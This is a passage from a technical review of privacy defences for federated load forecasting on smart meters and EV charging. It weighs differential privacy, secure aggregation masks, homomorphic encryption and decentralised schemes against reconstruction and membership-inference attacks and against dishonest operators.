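Dai and colleagues are the exception. They ran a simple membership inference attack, which flags a record as a member if the model's error on it is below the average training error. The attack's score is the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The attack scored 0.33 with client noise at an ε of 4 and 0.59 with server noise at an ε of 8. At an ε of 12, neither variant protected much better than training without noise. Scores of 0.33 and 0.59 still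 indicate substantial leakage, and a stronger attack would probably do better, since this one used no shadow models. The setting that best stopped the attack also made the appliance detector nearly useless.

The best evidence that noise protects against reconstruction comes from images. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues attacked the gradient of a single handwritten digit with the squared-distance search. The attack recovered a recognisable digit from the unprotected gradient, but only noise when DP-SGD was used at an ε of 8. An attacker can still become nearly certain about membership at that ε, because confirming a guess takes far less information than rebuilding an image. They didn't test an attack trained on noisy gradients, a type that Wu and colleagues found much better at recovering data despite noise.

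They also tested PDP-SGD, which its inventors presented as differentially private. It replaces the noise with a penalty on large weights. The attack recovered the digit as well as it did without any protection. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues suggest that the method satisfies the definition but perturbs the gradient in the wrong way. A simpler explanation is that it doesn't satisfy the definition, because the penalty contains no randomness and an observer can rule out wrong guesses with certainty, as with NODE's fixed angle.

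*IntraShuffler* (2026) has the most relevant test design for meters. It covers households in London and in the US Pecan Street data. Each household trains for two passes per round and adds its own noise, with an ε between 0.5 and 8. The attacker uses load data from an earlier period, which doesn't overlap with the victims' data, to generate gradients with different amounts of noise. The attacker then trains a network to remove the noise, with the client's ε as an input, and so knows as much about the noise as a server's operator would. A second model learns what gradients from load data typically look like.

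The ε in this design applies to a single round, so the total after many rounds is much higher. An audit should use the same kind of attacker, but give it all the updates a household sends during training, and report the household's total ε next to the attack's results.

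## Hide individual updates from the server

The server needs only the sum of the households' updates to train the model. In secure aggregation, households disguise their updates so that the disguises cancel out in the sum. The server's operator gets the exact total but can't read any single update. Adding noise, by contrast, changes the sum and makes forecasts worse.

### Masks that cancel out

Suppose households A, B and C each have an update consisting of one number. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one household adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 1, A and C on 2, and B and C on 3.

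| Household | Update | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +1 +2 | 3.4 |
| B | −0.1 | −1 +3 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.3 | −2 −3 | −4.7 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Masks this small still leak some information, since an upload of 3.4 makes an update of 50 unlikely. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by converting the updates to whole numbers in a fixed range and having totals that pass the highest number start again from zero, as on a clock. Each mask is equally likely to be any number in the range, so each upload is too.

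A real update needs a separate mask for every weight. To save traffic, each pair of households agrees on one short secret, called a seed, and both feed it to a program that expands it into the same long list of random-looking numbers. The idea comes partly from electricity metering. Bonawitz and colleagues describe their protocol as quite similar to a 2011 smart-meter scheme by Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia.

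The households need new masks in every round. Suppose they reuse the old ones in the next round, when their updates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They upload 3.1, 2.2 and −4.7. The operator subtracts the first round's uploads and finds that A's update fell by 0.3, B's rose by 0.3 and C's stayed the same. If the operator also learns one of A's updates, it can calculate A's update in every other round that used the same mask.

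Mixing the round number into the seed, as *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) does, solves this problem. Agreeing on new seeds every round also works, but *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) notes that the overhead grows steeply with the number of clients.

### When a meter drops out

If C loses its connection before uploading, the server has 3.4 + 1.9 = 5.3, but the updates of A and B add up to only 0.3. The remaining 5 comes from the masks they share with C. Without a way to remove these masks, one failed meter would make the whole round unusable.

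In the 2017 protocol, each household splits the key used to generate its masks into pieces and gives one to every other household before uploading. Any large enough group can rebuild the key from its pieces, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. If C drops out, the remaining households send their pieces of C's key to the server, which works out the masks and subtracts them.

This creates a new risk if C was only slow. If its upload of −4.7 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the operator can add back the 5 and read C's update, 0.3. Each household therefore adds a second mask of its own and shares pieces of it with the others too. For each participant, the others release the pieces of the pairwise key if it dropped out, or the pieces of the second mask if it uploaded in time, but never both. If C's second mask is 7, its late upload is 2.3, and removing the pairwise masks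 leaves 7.3, which doesn't reveal C's update.

A dishonest operator could collect both kinds of pieces by telling some households that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't. If rebuilding a secret takes more than half of the households, this attack fails because there aren't enough of them for two separate groups. But if up to a third might secretly cooperate with the operator, the threshold has to exceed two-thirds, so the round fails when a third or more drop out. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme that resists T colluding households and still recovers the sum if at least T + 1 remain online.

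Dropouts also make the protocol slow. In Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype, with 500 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, the server needed 2 seconds when no clients dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. The server takes longer because it must regenerate every mask that a missing client shared with the others. An overnight training run can tolerate this delay.

The traffic is also manageable. By their formula, each household would transfer about 0.4 MB per round instead of 0.1 MB, assuming 1,024 households, 16-bit numbers and a forecaster with 46,860 weights.

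### Masked updates for car charging

*SecFD-FL* (Rashid, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) used masking in forecasting the load from charging electric cars. The researchers tested two groups of clients, one of five public charging stations in Palo Alto, California, and the other of five cars from EV WATTS, a collection of charging records. They converted the charging sessions to hourly loads by spreading each session's energy over the hours it lasted.

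Each client splits its load into up to 12 component series, from quick fluctuations to slow trends. One recurrent network (a GRU) handles the six fastest and another the six slowest. Together they use the past 24 hours to forecast the next hour. Training takes 50 rounds, and in each round a client makes 15 passes over its own data before uploading its masked weights.

Rashid and colleagues then used the squared-distance search by Zhu and colleagues to attack one client's gradient in each group. The table gives the correlation between the reconstructed and true data, and the forecasting error (root mean squared error) for the same model trained with and without masks.

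| Clients | Correlation, raw | Correlation, masked | Error without masks | Error with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 0.689 | 0.086 | 2.36 kWh | 2.28 kWh |
| Five stations | 0.626 | 0.040 | 0.689 kWh | 0.689 kWh |

The masks cancel out, so as expected they cause no loss of accuracy. Rashid and colleagues write that the masked and unmasked versions differ by less than 0.001 on both data sets, but their figures for the cars differ by 0.08 kWh. The masked version did better, which the masks can't explain, so the gap probably reflects random variation between training runs. Plain federated averaging, without the split into fast and slow series, had an even lower error on the cars, 2.08 kWh.

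The result isn't quite the "bit-identical" one they describe, because adding the masks introduces rounding errors. The masks are floating-point numbers with a standard deviation of 1,000, while a typical weighted contribution is about 0.002. A 32-bit number near 700 has a rounding error of up to 0.00003, or about 1.5% of that contribution. This error is harmless here, and integer arithmetic would avoid it.

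The attack results are less informative than the table suggests. In the masked case, the attack searched for readings whose gradient matched almost entirely random noise, so it was bound to fail. In the raw case, it attacked a gradient, but a car actually uploads the result of more than 1,600 training steps, so an unprotected version of the scheme would probably leak less than a correlation of 0.689 implies.

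### Weak points in the charging scheme

The formula for the masks in SecFD-FL depends only on seeds that the clients exchange once at the start, not on the round number. Rashid and colleagues write that clients generate their masks in each round, but if the software restarts the generator from the same seed each time, the masks repeat. The operator could then subtract successive uploads, as in the example with three households. If the generator continues from where it stopped, the masks are new. Anyone who wants to use the scheme should check which of these the code does.

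The formula also doesn't distinguish between the two networks. They have the same layout and 23,430 weights each, so the same seeds could give both networks the same masks within a round. Subtracting one network's masked weights from the other's would then cancel the masks. Adding the round number and the network's name to the seed would fix both problems with almost no overhead.

Clients also send the server an unmasked "spectral signature", which it uses to give more weight to clients that resemble the rest. Rashid and colleagues say that the signature preserves strict privacy, but it does leak a little information. To compute it, a client averages each of its six slow series over the whole training period, applies a Fourier transform to the six averages and scales the result to length 1. Because of the transform's symmetry, only three independent numbers remain, far too few to encode a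 charging history. But they do show which clients are alike, and because they are stable, they might help someone recognise a client in another data set.

Rashid and colleagues didn't attack the sum of the updates, which the server receives in readable form by design. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. If each of the five clients sent one gradient from 64 windows, the sum would be a weighted gradient of 320 windows. With more than 1,600 steps per client, exact reconstruction of ordinary days looks unlikely. Rare events are the greater worry because they tend to dominate an update. One of the five cars had several hours above 100 kWh. If traces of such an hour survived in the sum, the operator would only need to work out which of the five cars they came from.

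A proper test would attack the sum of five real updates and compare each reconstruction with the data of all five clients. It should also include clients who collude with the operator, since four of them together would reveal the fifth client's update even if the masking were perfect.

### Adding up encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers that it can't read. In the Paillier method, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the original numbers. The clients encrypt their weights, the server combines them, and the clients decrypt the result.

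*A federated LSTM network for load forecasting using multi-source data* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tried this on national electricity loads, with 13 European countries as clients in one test and 9 in another. To save time, the researchers encrypted only the first and last layers, which hold about half of the weights. Accuracy stayed about the same. The table gives the average time each of the 13 clients needed for 100 passes over its data.

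| Model | No encryption | 256-bit key | 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 212 s | 218 s | 236 s |
| GRU | 202 s | 213 s | 213 s |
| Two-directional LSTM | 331 s | 351 s | 373 s |

The overhead is only 3% to 13%, but neither key is secure. Breaking a Paillier key means splitting a large number into its two prime factors. An ordinary computer can factor a 256-bit number of this kind, and researchers first factored a 512-bit one in 1999. NIST asks for at least 2,048 bits.

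For the LSTM, doubling the key length roughly quadrupled the time encryption added, from 6 to 24 seconds. If each further doubling multiplies that time by four to eight, a 2,048-bit key would add 6 to 25 minutes to the three and a half minutes of training. Each encrypted weight would take 512 bytes instead of 4, unless the clients pack several weights into one encrypted number. Pairwise masks give the server the same sum with far less work.

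Two other choices weaken the scheme. The server can read the unencrypted half of each client's weights, and a gradient search can work with part of an update. All clients also share one decryption key, so any client that intercepts another's upload, or gets it from the operator, can read it. The team cites curious participants as a reason for encrypting, but a shared key doesn't stop them. The team didn't test any attack.

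### Training without a server

Without a server, a household's neighbours in the network receive its updates. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving decentralised federated learning for short-term load forecasting*, assume that these neighbours are honest but curious and pool what they learn.

One scheme splits each household's weights into pieces, one for each neighbour. The households combine the pieces they receive and pass on only the combined results, then average repeatedly with their neighbours until all have nearly the same model. A household's own weights stay secret as long as at least one of its neighbours is honest.

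The test used half-hourly data from 30 Irish households and a forecasting model with 10,001 weights. Its error was almost the same as with a central server. Sharing and averaging took at most about 0.4 seconds per household per round, compared with 316 seconds for the team's run of ordinary federated averaging.

However, all of this ran on one laptop, so the figures don't include the time needed to send data. The households needed 10 exchanges in a densely connected network, but about 2,000 on a standard 37-node model of a suburban power grid. At 4 bytes per weight, 2,000 exchanges would require each household to send 80 MB to each neighbour in every round.

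The guarantee has a weakness on the same grid, which branches like a tree, so households at the ends of the lines have only one neighbour. If that neighbour is curious, the household has no honest neighbour to protect it. Designers should therefore choose the communication links separately from the power lines and give every household several neighbours.

Splitting updates into pieces also works with a server. *FedTP-NILM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for load disaggregation in industrial parks. Each of the five clients splits its gradient into five random pieces that sum to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Every client then adds up the pieces it holds and sends the subtotal to the server, which adds the subtotals, so the operator never receives a single client's gradient.

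The method is simple, but it needs every client to finish. If one drops out after sending its pieces, its subtotal is missing and the server can't compute the sum. This may be acceptable for five factories with reliable connections, but not for thousands of meters. Each client must also send every other client a piece as long as the gradient itself, so with 1,000 clients, each sends 999 pieces. The pieces must be encrypted in transit, because an operator who relays them in readable form can add them up.

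The team reports F1 scores above 0.92 for detecting when three sites, including a charging station with solar panels, were drawing power. The data were hourly readings from the team's own simulator. They argue that nobody can reconstruct a client's gradient. This argument is sound for a single piece, but they did not test attacks on the pieces or the sum.

### How much the sum gives away

The summed update reveals less about each household as more households contribute to it. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures this leakage as mutual information, the number of bits the summed update reveals about one client's data. According to the summary in *ACCESS-FL* (2024), the theoretical limit on the leakage is inversely proportional to the number of users when each sends a single gradient. In tests on images, the leakage also fell with larger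 batches and rose with more training rounds.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out that this measure is an average. It therefore gives no guarantee for the worst case, such as a household on an unusual day.

The sums from different rounds can also reveal more together than separately. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) reports that reconstruction attacks are less effective on sums of more than 100 updates, but it also describes a way to recover individual updates from such sums and link them to users. If 100 meters take part in one round and 99 of the same meters in the next, the difference between the two sums reveals a lot about the missing meter, especially late in training, when updates change little from round to round. Keeping the group fixed for several rounds avoids such differences, but leakage still grows over time.

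### Operators who break the rules

All of this assumes that the operator follows the protocol. A dishonest one can attack the sum without touching the masks.

An operator may be able to get around masks by changing the model. Diana and colleagues' attack uses specially designed weights to separate the records in a batch, and a sum over many households is in effect one large batch. Masks alone may therefore not stop the attack, although they hide which household a record came from. An operator could also send different models to different households, so that only one household's data has much effect on the sum. Households can guard against this by comparing a short fingerprint of the weights they received, but the comparison won't reveal a harmful model sent to everyone.

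The operator can also isolate a household's update by choosing the participants. If 99 of 100 "meters" are programs run by the operator, the sum contains only one real household's update. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a trusted register of keys, so that households can check that the others exist. An earlier version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), accepted this risk for phones that can't verify one another. For smart meters, an independent body should keep the register, because a supplier that both runs the server and issues the keys could register any number of fake customers.

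The operator can also make the group smaller by falsely reporting that households dropped out. In the stronger version of the 2017 protocol, the households sign the list of participants so that the operator can't show them different lists. In *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the devices that help remove the masks stop the round if the server reports more dropouts than an agreed limit.

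In SecFD-FL, the operator could isolate one client's model without any of these tricks. The server calculates a factor that sets how much each client counts in the slow half of the model, and each client multiplies its model weights by its factor before masking them. If the operator set the factor to zero for four of five clients, the sum would be the fifth client's model. The clients should reject such factors or calculate the factors themselves.

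In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that a fully compromised server is often too strong an assumption, and they worry more about clients. In their attack on image models, a client sends manipulated updates to make other clients' data easier to reconstruct, and some standard defences improved the reconstructions by 10% to 15%. Masks make such clients harder to catch because nobody can inspect an individual update, and Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol doesn't check whether updates are plausible.

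Even if everyone is honest, masking the updates doesn't change the finished model, so membership inference works just as well against it. Only noise limits this attack. With masks, each household can add a small share of the noise, so nobody has to trust the server to add it.
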